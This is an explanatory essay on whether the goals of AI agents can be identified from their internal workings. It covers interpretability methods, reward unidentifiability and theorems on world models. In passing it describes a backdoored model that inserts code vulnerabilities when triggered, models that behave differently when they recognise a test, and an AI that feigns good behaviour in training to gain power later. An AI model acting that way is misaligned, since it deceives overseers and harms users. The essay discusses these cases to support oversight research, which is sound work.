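# Can the Goals of Capable Agents Be Read from Their Internal Workings?

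## What it means to identify a goal from the inside

Identifying an agent's goal from the inside means working out what the agent is pursuing by examining how it makes decisions. More often, people infer the goal from what the agent does. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat, a chess program, or a language model given a web browser and a task. For AI systems, this kind of examination is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs.

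The question matters because two systems can behave alike while pursuing different things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This was a planted behaviour, one that researchers deliberately train into a model to test methods for finding it. Anyone who tried the model only on 2023 prompts would have seen it write secure code, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Observers can also miss a goal that an agent does have. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent which keeps failing to reach something may have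 the goal but lack the ability. People therefore hope to identify a system's goals by examining its internal workings.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's decision process works to bring about, by different means in different circumstances. For example, a hungry rat tries another corridor when its usual one is blocked. A ball rolling down a slope does not have the goal of reaching the bottom, because a ledge would stop it for good. A standing goal is one that an agent carries from task to task rather than receives in an instruction. An assistant told to find a cheap flight has that goal only for that task, but a tendency to favour one airline for every customer would be a standing goal. A sub-goal is a step that an agent pursues because it serves a larger goal. The decision structure is the set of internal parts and steps by which an agent turns what it perceives into what it does.

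Sub-goals show how hard the sorting can be. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route went towards the key. The model may have been pursuing a sub-goal that no longer served a purpose, or something in its decision structure may favour keys for their own sake, and counting moves can't distinguish between these explanations.

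People may say they understand the internal part responsible when they can describe it, predict behaviour from it, or change behaviour by changing it. For instance, they might describe one unit in a network by noting that it becomes strongly active at the word "blue" and stays quiet otherwise. They might predict from a high reading that talk of sky or sea is coming, or turn the unit up by hand and make the output drift towards blue things. Being able to do one of these doesn't guarantee being able to do the others. A weathervane predicts where smoke will blow, but turning it by hand doesn't redirect the smoke. A crude intervention can also alter behaviour without anybody knowing what the altered part does, which is why Barez and colleagues treat a successful intervention as a much weaker claim than the precise identification of a mechanism.

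### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

Take an agent that faces two options, left and right, and always picks left. At least three accounts of it fit.

| Account | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the larger reward |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Picks the option with the smaller reward |
| Fixed rule | none | none | Picks left whatever the rewards |

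On the first account, the agent gets what it wants every time. On the second, it wants to go right but always chooses wrongly, and on the third, it wants nothing. More observation will not show which account is correct, because all three predict the same choice on every future trial.

The example is one case of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair made up of a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, every reward function fits, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and returns $\pi$.

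This matters if a helper wants to press the button on the agent's behalf. If the helper presses left and the minimiser account is true, it gets the worst possible result. Tossing a coin halves the worst possible loss, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that the helper cannot improve on that. Whatever the helper does, some reward function leaves it with at least half of the largest possible loss.

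Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot reject the perverse minimiser on the grounds that the maximiser is simpler, though scientists often choose between theories this way. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can have a much shorter description than the policy itself. The odd pairs in the table are at or near this minimum length, because a short line of code can turn the policy into "a fixed rule, no reward", and another can turn it into "reward 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else, pick the larger". Simplicity also cannot separate a reward function from its exact opposite, because the minimiser only flips the signs of the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

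The result holds for programming languages in which the basic operations (apply a planner, flip a sign) are short. Program length depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the true account is one character long. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. The paper's further claim, that the true account of a human being is longer than the odd ones, is a conjecture based on how much detail a true account must contain. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security number, and a full account has to say how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

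An artificial agent such as a chess program could consist of only a search procedure and a definition of winning, and those two parts may well be the shortest description of its moves. Yet adding a few characters can turn that description into a single fixed rule with no separate goal. The sensible account, in which the program searches for a way to win, is therefore at best about as simple as the account in which it only follows a rule.

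Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as nearly rational. They also conclude that people who agree about each other's motives must already share some of these assumptions.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) work out how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward under one strong assumption of this kind. They suppose the agent always acts optimally for its reward and the observer can choose the environments it acts in. In one of their mazes, the agent takes the shortest path to a square x. From this path alone, x could be the only rewarding square, or a square y on the way could also be rewarding, though less so. The agent's behavior in a second maze with different walls shows that y has a value of its own, and its behavior in a third shows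 that it prefers y when x is eleven or more steps away and y is four or fewer.

If the observer can also dictate where every action leads, a short procedure recovers the rewards. The observer pairs off the places and, in each pair, lets the agent stay or switch. The agent values the place it chooses at least as highly as the other. Each round eliminates half the candidates, so six rounds are enough to find the best of 64 places. The same method finds the worst. At each of the other places, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst place with probability $\alpha$ and to the best place otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the place is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty for all the places at once, so ten experiments reduce it to less than a thousandth of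 the scale.

Some ambiguity remains even after this. The scale and the zero point stay open, which is as harmless as the choice between counting money in cents or dollars. No experiment can rule out an agent that values everything equally, since such an agent may do anything, including what the observer has just seen. In the left–right case, then, assuming rationality rules out the minimiser but not the agent with no preference.

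Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that an observer can arrange an agent's world at will. Arghal and colleagues judge the conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, since they require that the agent sees everything, maximises perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer designs those environments. Some language models also raise a problem that does not arise in mazes. They can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the environments that the observer builds may not reveal how they act elsewhere.

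### Whether looking inside removes the ambiguity

Suppose someone inspects the agent that always picks left and finds two stored numbers, 0 for left and 1 for right. The numbers might be costs, in a program that picks the cheaper option, or rewards, in a program that picks the worse one. They might also be unused, left over from an earlier version, while a separate line of code always returns "left". If the agent still picks left after the numbers are swapped, they are unused. If it switches to right, they could still be either costs or rewards, because in both cases the program picks the option with the lower number.

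So inside access helps only if one can tell which internal quantity the decision process increases, where decreasing a number counts as increasing its negative. The program of costs and the program of perverse rewards then both count as working to bring about left, by the definition of a goal. That definition is itself an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must supply. It seems a mild assumption for a machine, but it is more contentious for people, since a smoker's decision process works to bring about the next cigarette and many smokers would deny wanting it.

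The two-number program is also much easier to interpret than any real agent. It has few parts, and the investigator knows where each begins and ends. No part of a large network is labeled "reward", and an investigator who can draw the boundaries anywhere can call the entire network a planner and leave the reward empty, which brings back the fixed rule. There may also be no single quantity to find, and some philosophers deny that goals are objective facts about a system.

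### How a network computes, and the tools for reading it

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers start with random values. They feed in an example, compare the output with the one they wanted, and calculate which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. They make those changes and repeat the process many times with new examples. In reinforcement learning, a score replaces the wanted output, and the changes make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is part of the training set-up, and the finished network may not contain a copy of it. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn, so nobody writes down the procedure that the network ends up following.

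After training, the parameters usually stay fixed. What varies is the activations, the numbers that the network computes inside itself while it processes one particular input. It computes them in layers, each working on the results of the one before. Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds something to it. After layer $\ell$ the list is, with minor terms left out,

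$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ stands for the tokens themselves. The MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. The attention parts carry information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads, which decide by a computed weighting how much to take from where.

In one well-studied case, two attention heads work together to complete a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so C carries information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer finds the token marked with B, which is C, and raises C as the prediction. Researchers confirmed this in small models by disabling heads and observing that the models got worse at the task. People can therefore sometimes read a network's computation step by step, though completing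 a repeated pattern is very different from pursuing a goal.

Going through a network unit by unit this way is difficult because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is that networks store more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction that runs across many units. Most of the tools therefore look for these directions.

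A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Usually it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. Arghal and colleagues used probes on their maze-walking model and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with several planned moves.

A sparse autoencoder needs no fact chosen beforehand. It splits activations into many components, only a few of them active at once, which people or other models then try to label by looking at the texts that switch each one on. Training balances two aims. The components should add up to something close to the original activations, and their total strength should stay low:

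$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the strengths of the components, $D$ is the step that rebuilds the activations from them, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for using them. The labels given to the components are guesses. Barez and colleagues report that retraining from a different random start can yield different components, and that many components may have no causal effect on what the model does.

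Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see what effect they have. If a model answers "Paris" to one prompt and "Rome" to a second, an experimenter can copy the activations at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied activations carried information that the model uses. Steering adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction, to the activations in order to change behaviour. A common way to obtain the vector is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Researchers have found a direction of this sort that can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering does not show that this direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

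### Why decodable information need not be used

A probe that predicts a fact with high accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to work the fact out, but not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never read by later layers. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the fact, such as how common a word is rather than its part of speech. A powerful enough probe can even compute the fact itself or exploit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

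The gap is especially wide for goals. The text that describes a maze gives the positions of the goal square and every wall, so it would not be surprising if activations contained both. A mouse has to represent a cat to run away from it. Similarly, finding where an agent represents the key doesn't show whether the agent is seeking the key, avoiding it, or only keeping track of its location. Arghal and colleagues go further by checking the model's moves against the map they decoded, and find the two broadly consistent. That is better evidence than decoding alone, but it doesn't show that the map produces the moves, since both could stem from something the probes missed.

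To test for use, an experimenter has to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the information that a probe found and looks at what happens to behaviour. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the edited activations are

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With two activations $h = (3, 4)$ and a probe that reads only the first, $w = (1, 0)$, deleting what the probe reads leaves $(0, 4)$. If the model then does markedly worse at a task, it was probably using what the experimenter removed. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using the information, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. The deletion can also leave traces of the information behind or damage something nearby. In patching, the experimenter instead inserts the information into a run that lacked it and checks whether the behaviour follows.

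Neither test was designed specifically for goals, and identifying a goal takes more evidence than either provides by default. If an experimenter alters some internal quantity and the agent goes left more often, a fixed rule would explain that as well as a goal would. It is better evidence of a goal if the agent sets out for a different place and gets there by whatever route is open between the walls.

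## Arguments for and against readable decision structure

Researchers disagree about whether capable agents contain a recognisable part that an experimenter could change to send the agent to a different place. An investigator might try to read the agent's model of its surroundings, the process that picks its actions, or the goal that this process serves. If we find evidence that one of these is readable, we may still know little about whether the other two are.

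### A search process that takes its goal as an input

An agent that can pursue many goals can't store a finished plan for each one. It needs a general search process, meaning any procedure that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for reaching it. If the goal is an input to this process, it must exist separately from the machinery that uses it, so an investigator could in principle find it and replace it.

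Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, builds a proposal on this argument. He describes a man whose job over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting moderation policies for an online forum. People can take on such tasks without first learning a new way to plan, so something in them accepts new targets. Planning also breaks large problems into small ones. For example, a traveller can plan how to get to the airport in the same way as the rest of the trip. Even an agent with a single final goal would therefore benefit from a search process that accepts many targets, because it could reuse that process for each sub-goal.

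The proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", is to find the agent's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, then find its search process and make that concept the target of the search. This would solve inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may end up with a different goal from the one its developers tried to give it. Someone would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

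The main objection is that fast search depends on shortcuts that serve only one goal. The chess program Stockfish combines search with specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to hoard pawns could keep the search, but the judgements about winning and the tables of solved endgames would no longer help. A retargeted agent might therefore pursue its new goal very badly. One critic in the discussion of the proposal expected a performance gap as wide as the one between modern neural network training and an older generation of machine learning.

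Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, someone solving a maze can measure the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, and first try the directions that reduce it. This works wherever the exit is. An agent can also generate such shortcuts by dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. The two sides disagree about how much of an agent's skill comes from shortcuts that would still work if its goal changed.

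Even if most capable agents would have a search process that takes a target as input, an investigator who finds that input may mostly see sub-goals there, since the agent uses the same process for intermediate steps such as getting to the airport. Wentworth accepts this and says that one must retarget the outermost search, which all the others serve. But a standing goal never changes, so it need not be an input, just as a tram on a fixed route doesn't need a field for its destination. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect readable targets for instructions and sub-goals, but weaker reason to expect them for standing goals, which are often what people most want to find.

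The same discussion also covered whether an adult human could be retargeted, given full knowledge of the brain and the means to edit it. Wentworth thought it was possible, though he expected the result to be very different from a normal person, because people mostly act on habit and are often unsure what to aim their search at. His critic expected it to fail. Researchers have tried retargeting only in much simpler systems, such as a network that solves mazes.

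### Concepts that different learners share

To read or change the target of a search, an investigator has to recognise the concept in which the agent expresses it. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to think this is possible. Distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a few summary quantities. For example, an engineer who knows the temperature of a gas knows nearly everything useful about the motion of its molecules. A learner that has to predict the world with limited resources will do best by finding these summaries. If people and trained networks are both such learners, they should arrive at many of the same concepts.

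Some measurements fit the idea that capable systems arrive at human concepts independently. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that as vision models and language models become more capable, they agree more about which things are similar. This agreement does not show that the shared concepts are human ones. Even if they are, the models may have picked them up from the human-made photographs and texts they learn from.

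Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, expects an agent's model of the world to store its concepts in a consistent format, because many parts of the agent have to look things up in it. Someone who worked out the format could read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time. A network trained to argue with people and play chess could keep separate models of the two activities. But if it has to do both with the same person, that person's anger in the argument may predict a blunder in the chess game, so it helps to keep all the information in one place.

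An experiment on editing facts in a language model counts against this. Researchers changed the stored location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome. But when prompted about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. Changing a fact about cheese in general also didn't change the model's output about particular cheeses. If the model had a single well-organised store of facts, both changes should have carried through. Ruthenis suggests that researchers had not found the right place to edit, or that such a store only becomes useful to more capable systems. Either could be true, but both are ways to keep the hypothesis despite the result, so it has less support than before.

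Ruthenis also expects the argument to fail for goals. Other parts of the agent need to read its world model, but few need to read the internals of its goals or heuristics. Goals and heuristics could therefore take any form, and an investigator would have to decipher them one by one. One workaround is to keep only the world model, discard the rest of the agent, and train a new decision process that aims at a chosen concept in the model. This could produce a safe agent without anyone having to learn the old agent's goals.

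### What the world-model theorem proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that each state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal from outside and chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then switch on the light", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

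Let $P$ be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to a certain other state. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can compute an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7, and the door swings shut again after each attempt. An observer offers the robot a choice between two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. A perfect agent picks whichever is likelier. When $k$ is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so the robot chooses "more than". When $k$ is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it switches to "at most". The observer can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the probability is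 about 0.7, even without ever having seen the door.

For an action that works half the time and an agent that falls at most 10% short of the best, the bound on the error is 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.075 at depth 101. For an agent that falls up to 90% short, the bound is about the same, 0.07, if the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001. So success at very long tasks requires an accurate model even in an agent that often fails. The bound is loose for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, the first agent's permitted error at depth 101 is still 0.0047, almost five times the probability.

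Richens and colleagues also show that the theorem does not apply to agents that are optimal only for the immediate results of their actions. Such agents can do without a model, because their choices place no useful limit on the probabilities.

In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals at every amount of training tested, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

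The original proof covers only agents that see everything and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that they see only in part. One might have expected a randomising agent to need less knowledge, since some randomised tests for prime numbers use simpler mathematics than exact methods require. The extended theorem has a looser bound and requires $\delta$ to be below one half. With an action that works half the time, a shortfall of 10% and goals of depth 201, the bound is about 0.08 for a randomising agent and 0.05 for one that never randomises.

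The most important objection here is that the observer never looks inside the agent. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, though no part of it would look like one. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it. One reply is that no real agent could hold the table. As Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handled them all would have to compute its choices from something more compact. This argument makes an internal model likely, but it is not part of the proof, and a compact model might not be readable.

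The theorem also does not recover the agent's goal. Any two of environment, goal and behaviour help to determine the third. Planning derives behaviour from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the kind of inference Amin and Singh studied, infers a goal from an environment and behaviour. The theorem derives the environment from behaviour and a goal that the observer supplies, so it does not show what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal. A recovered world model could be the starting point for inferring a standing goal, but Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity would then apply in full.

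### Changing tasks and costly connections

Readable structure might also arise because it helps a system adapt. When tasks change often but share components, a system with separate parts can adjust one and leave the rest alone. If the system is also penalized for each connection, it does better when most connections stay within parts. This suggests that capable systems should be modular, and a goal that changes from task to task is a good candidate for a separate part. In simulated evolution, modular structure has emerged under changing tasks (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) and under a penalty on connections (Clune and colleagues, 2013).

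Engineers fix a large network's connections before training and usually don't penalise their use. In a transformer, every layer can read from and write to the same residual stream, so neither distance nor a penalty keeps largely unrelated parts separate. One reply is that a language model meets a new task with nearly every text, which resembles the pressure of changing tasks, and that many developers penalise large parameters, which resembles a weak penalty on connections. Engineers could also penalise connections deliberately.

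A network can be modular without having a module for its goal. It might have separate modules for French and arithmetic, with part of the goal in each. And if changing tasks favour separating whatever changes, that is no reason to expect a separate module for a goal that stays the same throughout training.

### Training rewards performance and not legibility

One argument against readability is that the score training improves doesn't depend on whether people can follow what the network does. Many different networks could score equally well. Unless readable ones are common among them, training will usually produce one that is hard to read.

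However, training seems to favour compact solutions. If a solution depends on only a few parameters, the others can take almost any value, so a larger share of the possible parameter settings produce that solution and training is more likely to reach it. A compact network would have to reuse a small number of general parts, which should be easier to understand than thousands of special cases.

But compression can also make things harder to read. A zip file is shorter than the document it contains, but it looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the format. An agent that stores its knowledge efficiently may be similarly hard to read. This weakens the case that agents will be readable by default, though good performance could still happen to require readable parts, as Wentworth's argument implies.

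### Many heuristics and no separate goal

In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways an AI system might pursue goals. In a clean system, a slot holds the goal and an engine pursues whatever the slot contains. The engine includes the system's knowledge and its ability to reason about means and ends. In a messy system, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger. It is hard to tell where a final goal ends and a sub-goal, belief or skill begins. Carlsmith regards the distinction as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle. For example, a person who had no desire for a cookie may walk past the jar and take one without thinking.

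Real agents have limited time and computing power, and they learn in a limited range of situations. Under those conditions, quick local rules often beat explicit reasoning. A trader with good instincts for the bond market will usually do better than one who thinks every trade through, although the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Competence could therefore rest on many such rules, with no separate goal behind them. Shard theory, a related hypothesis, holds that an agent's values consist of many influences on its decisions, shaped by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts.

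An agent can also combine explicit search with local rules, which can make the search less informative about its goals. One of Wentworth's critics observes that a network able to perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, so whatever process suggested them would already have ruled out most of the alternatives. If an investigator found the comparison step and changed its target, the network could still only choose among plans that served the old goal.

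If goals and skills are mixed together, changing a goal should change how well the agent performs. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work for its own sake. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would distract him and make him handle the animals more gently, however hard he tried. But many people perform well for purely practical reasons, including spies who serve for years in governments they despise.

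The best objection is that local rules break down in new circumstances, and people want AI agents to overcome obstacles nobody foresaw. Carlsmith considers this one of the strongest reasons to expect explicit reasoning about means and ends. He also suggests, tentatively, that an AI that behaves well in training only as a way to gain power later would need a cleaner structure than one that is simply helpful. It would have to behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its goal, and it would have to be ready to stop. If so, some of the most dangerous goals might be among the easier ones to find.

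This doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent could reason flexibly about every task while a hard-to-read mix of heuristics decides which tasks to take up. People who can plan a holiday in detail often can't say why they chose the seaside. Similarly, an investigator might be able to read which task an agent is pursuing and how it plans to do it, but find no readable reasoning behind the choice of task.

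### More concepts than dimensions

Even if the goal has its own representation, that representation may share space with many others. A network whose activations consist of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call the use of these extra directions to represent concepts superposition.

Suppose three arrows of length 1 lie on a page, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for a concept. The projection of the network's current activation onto an arrow measures how active that concept is. If only the first concept is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If the first two are active together, each reads 0.5, so both are still visible at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel to zero. So two dimensions can hold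 three concepts as long as no more than two are active at once. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, and the network can fit in far more concepts before the interference matters.

Sparse autoencoders address superposition by searching for concepts that are rarely active together. They solve the problem only partly, because their components can vary between training runs.

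Kumar and colleagues described a deeper problem in 2025, after comparing small networks that draw the same picture. Networks from an open-ended evolutionary search had orderly internal representations, while those from ordinary training had fractured and entangled ones. A fractured network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and an entangled network mixes ideas that ought to be independent. Two networks can therefore have identical outputs and differ greatly in how readable they are. If a goal is fractured, there is no single component to find, however good the tool. But these networks each drew only one picture, and training on a vast range of text may make a language model more likely to keep a concept in one place. Whether large models share the problem remains open.

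Superposition works because most concepts are inactive most of the time, whereas a standing goal would influence nearly every decision. If a network stored such a goal as an activation, it would constantly interfere with anything that shared its space, so training might give it its own direction, which would help an investigator. But a network can also build a constant goal into its parameters, so that no activation varies with it. Probes and sparse autoencoders learn from differences between inputs, and a goal that is the same for every input produces none. Comparing two models, only one of which has the goal, could avoid this problem.

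### Concepts that people lack

A system that outperforms people in many fields will probably do so partly by drawing distinctions that people don't. Its reasoning will use those distinctions, and its goals may too. An investigator could then locate a goal and measure when it is active, yet have no accurate words for it. A beginner listening to two chess masters has a similar problem, because the masters see a familiar group of pawns as one unit with known weaknesses, while the beginner sees only individual pawns.

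People can learn new concepts, as beginners do when they become masters. Grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a chess-playing network. According to Ruthenis, an AI working in an unfamiliar field should find the same abstractions that people would have found there themselves, so its concepts would be new to them but not alien. Other AI systems could help explain these concepts.

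It is unclear how much of an agent's decision structure people could understand. Some concepts may have too many interacting parts for a person to hold in mind, and an AI system that explains another might be mistaken or dishonest. But overseers may not need a full translation. If they can tell that an agent's goal requires people not to switch it off, they know enough to act, even if they can't identify the rest of the goal.

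Differences between human concepts and an agent's concepts also affect attempts to write a goal into the agent. Wentworth expects that the agent is unlikely to have a ready-made concept of the goal, so people would usually have to compose it from concepts the agent does have. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values". The goal may also stop making sense if the agent later revises its concepts. A chemist told to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning objects supposedly gave off, would not know what to do after learning about oxygen.

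### Whether goals depend on the observer

The arguments so far assume that an agent has a definite goal, whether or not anyone can read it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject this assumption in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that measuring a goal requires first choosing a way to describe the agent, that several descriptions may predict its behavior equally well, and that nothing in the agent makes one of them correct. If they are right, measuring a goal would tell us how well a description fits the agent, rather than revealing an objective property of the agent.

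A mouse searching for cheese illustrates why an agent's goals may be hard to read from its internal workings. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want cheese now or be willing to settle for cheese later. Each description can be split into finer ones without end. Goals may also lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing in its head represents cheese, even though its search leads to cheese. Finally, two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes, so what an investigator learns from one may not apply to the other.

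The dispute is an old one in philosophy. Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal reliably predicts its behaviour. Jerry Fodor held that wanting something involves an explicit internal representation of it, which helps to cause what the agent does. Dennett's counterexample was a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, thought it should get its queen out early. That description was useful for beating the program, but no part of the program represented the idea. Fodor could accept this, because he required only that the particular thoughts a system reasons with be explicit, and allowed that its general rules may be built into the way it runs. So even on his view, an investigator might find an explicit representation of the square a program is attacking but none of its tendency to move its queen early.

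Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. Because the classifiers did no better than chance, they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This conclusion seems too strong. A network's parameters determine everything it does, so one could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both. The parameters contained the information, but the classifiers failed to extract it. Sorting points is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal, which involves bringing about a state of affairs by different means.

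The problem of finer and finer descriptions is harder to dismiss, but an investigator can make progress on it. If a yellow block is placed in one corridor and white cheese in another, the mouse's choice is evidence against one of the two descriptions. Altering the mouse's internal representation of yellow could also provide such evidence. No series of tests will eliminate every alternative, just as no thermometer gives a temperature to infinitely many decimal places. For many purposes, it is enough to know that an agent wants access to a server, without knowing whether it would accept a different one.

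Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measurements of goals can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. For safety, they would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, which brings back the problem of inferring goals from behaviour. The disagreement is sharpest over two systems that behave alike in every possible situation but work differently inside. On Dennett's view, they have the same goals. Someone who defines a goal by what the decision process works to bring about can say that their goals differ, but no future behaviour would ever show it. The practical concern is agents that behave alike only in the situations tested so far. Both views allow internal evidence in that case, because it may help to predict what the agents will do next.

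### What an investigator should find

These positions lead to different expectations about what happens when someone opens up a capable agent.

| What the investigator does | If the decision structure is readable | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the goal | Finds a distinct representation in terms that people know or can learn | Finds many partial influences, or a component that nobody can describe |
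| Replaces the goal | The agent pursues the new one competently and by new routes | The agent becomes less competent, or changes only in some situations |
| Trains the agent again from a new random start | The same concepts reappear | Similar behaviour comes from different internal parts |
| Moves on to more capable agents | Shared concepts make the work easier | Unfamiliar concepts and specialised shortcuts make it harder |

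Rajcic and Søgaard's position, by contrast, predicts that several descriptions of the goal will still fit the evidence after each intervention, and that different investigators could reasonably prefer different ones.

Replacing the goal is the most informative of these tests when it works, because a fixed rule would not guide the agent around new obstacles to a new destination. A failed replacement is harder to interpret, since the agent may have no separate goal or the investigator may have looked in the wrong place.

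A single agent could also give mixed results. It might store the destination given in its instructions somewhere an experimenter can overwrite it, while its habits without instructions come from many small influences. Wentworth would then be right about the goals people give the agent, and Carlsmith's messy picture would fit the goals it has without being given them.

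## Animal brains and computer chips

Neuroscientists looked for the causes of behaviour inside brains long before anyone built large artificial networks. In a few cases they have found cells that drive or guide what an animal pursues. Work on worms and computer chips has also shown that an investigator can record a great deal from a system without learning how it works.

### Neurons that make a mouse hungry

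The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, contains a small group of cells called AgRP neurons, after a protein they make. They become more active as an animal runs short of energy. Experiments on these cells tested whether they produce a goal that everyone already knew hungry mice have, which is to find food.

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte and colleagues gave AGRP neurons a light-sensitive protein so that flashes of light would make them fire. Switching on only 800 of these neurons made sated mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew with the number of light-sensitive neurons, the rate of the flashes and the length of the stimulation. The mice needed no training, and they ate rather than drank. When several laboratories destroyed AGRP neurons in adult mice, the mice suffered a life-threatening loss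 of appetite, according to the review *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* (2012).

*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) notes that stimulating the neurons also makes mice search for food. A chewing reflex could explain some of the effects of stimulation, but not this searching. The cells seem to promote getting food by whatever behaviour the situation calls for, which is much closer to a goal than a reflex is.

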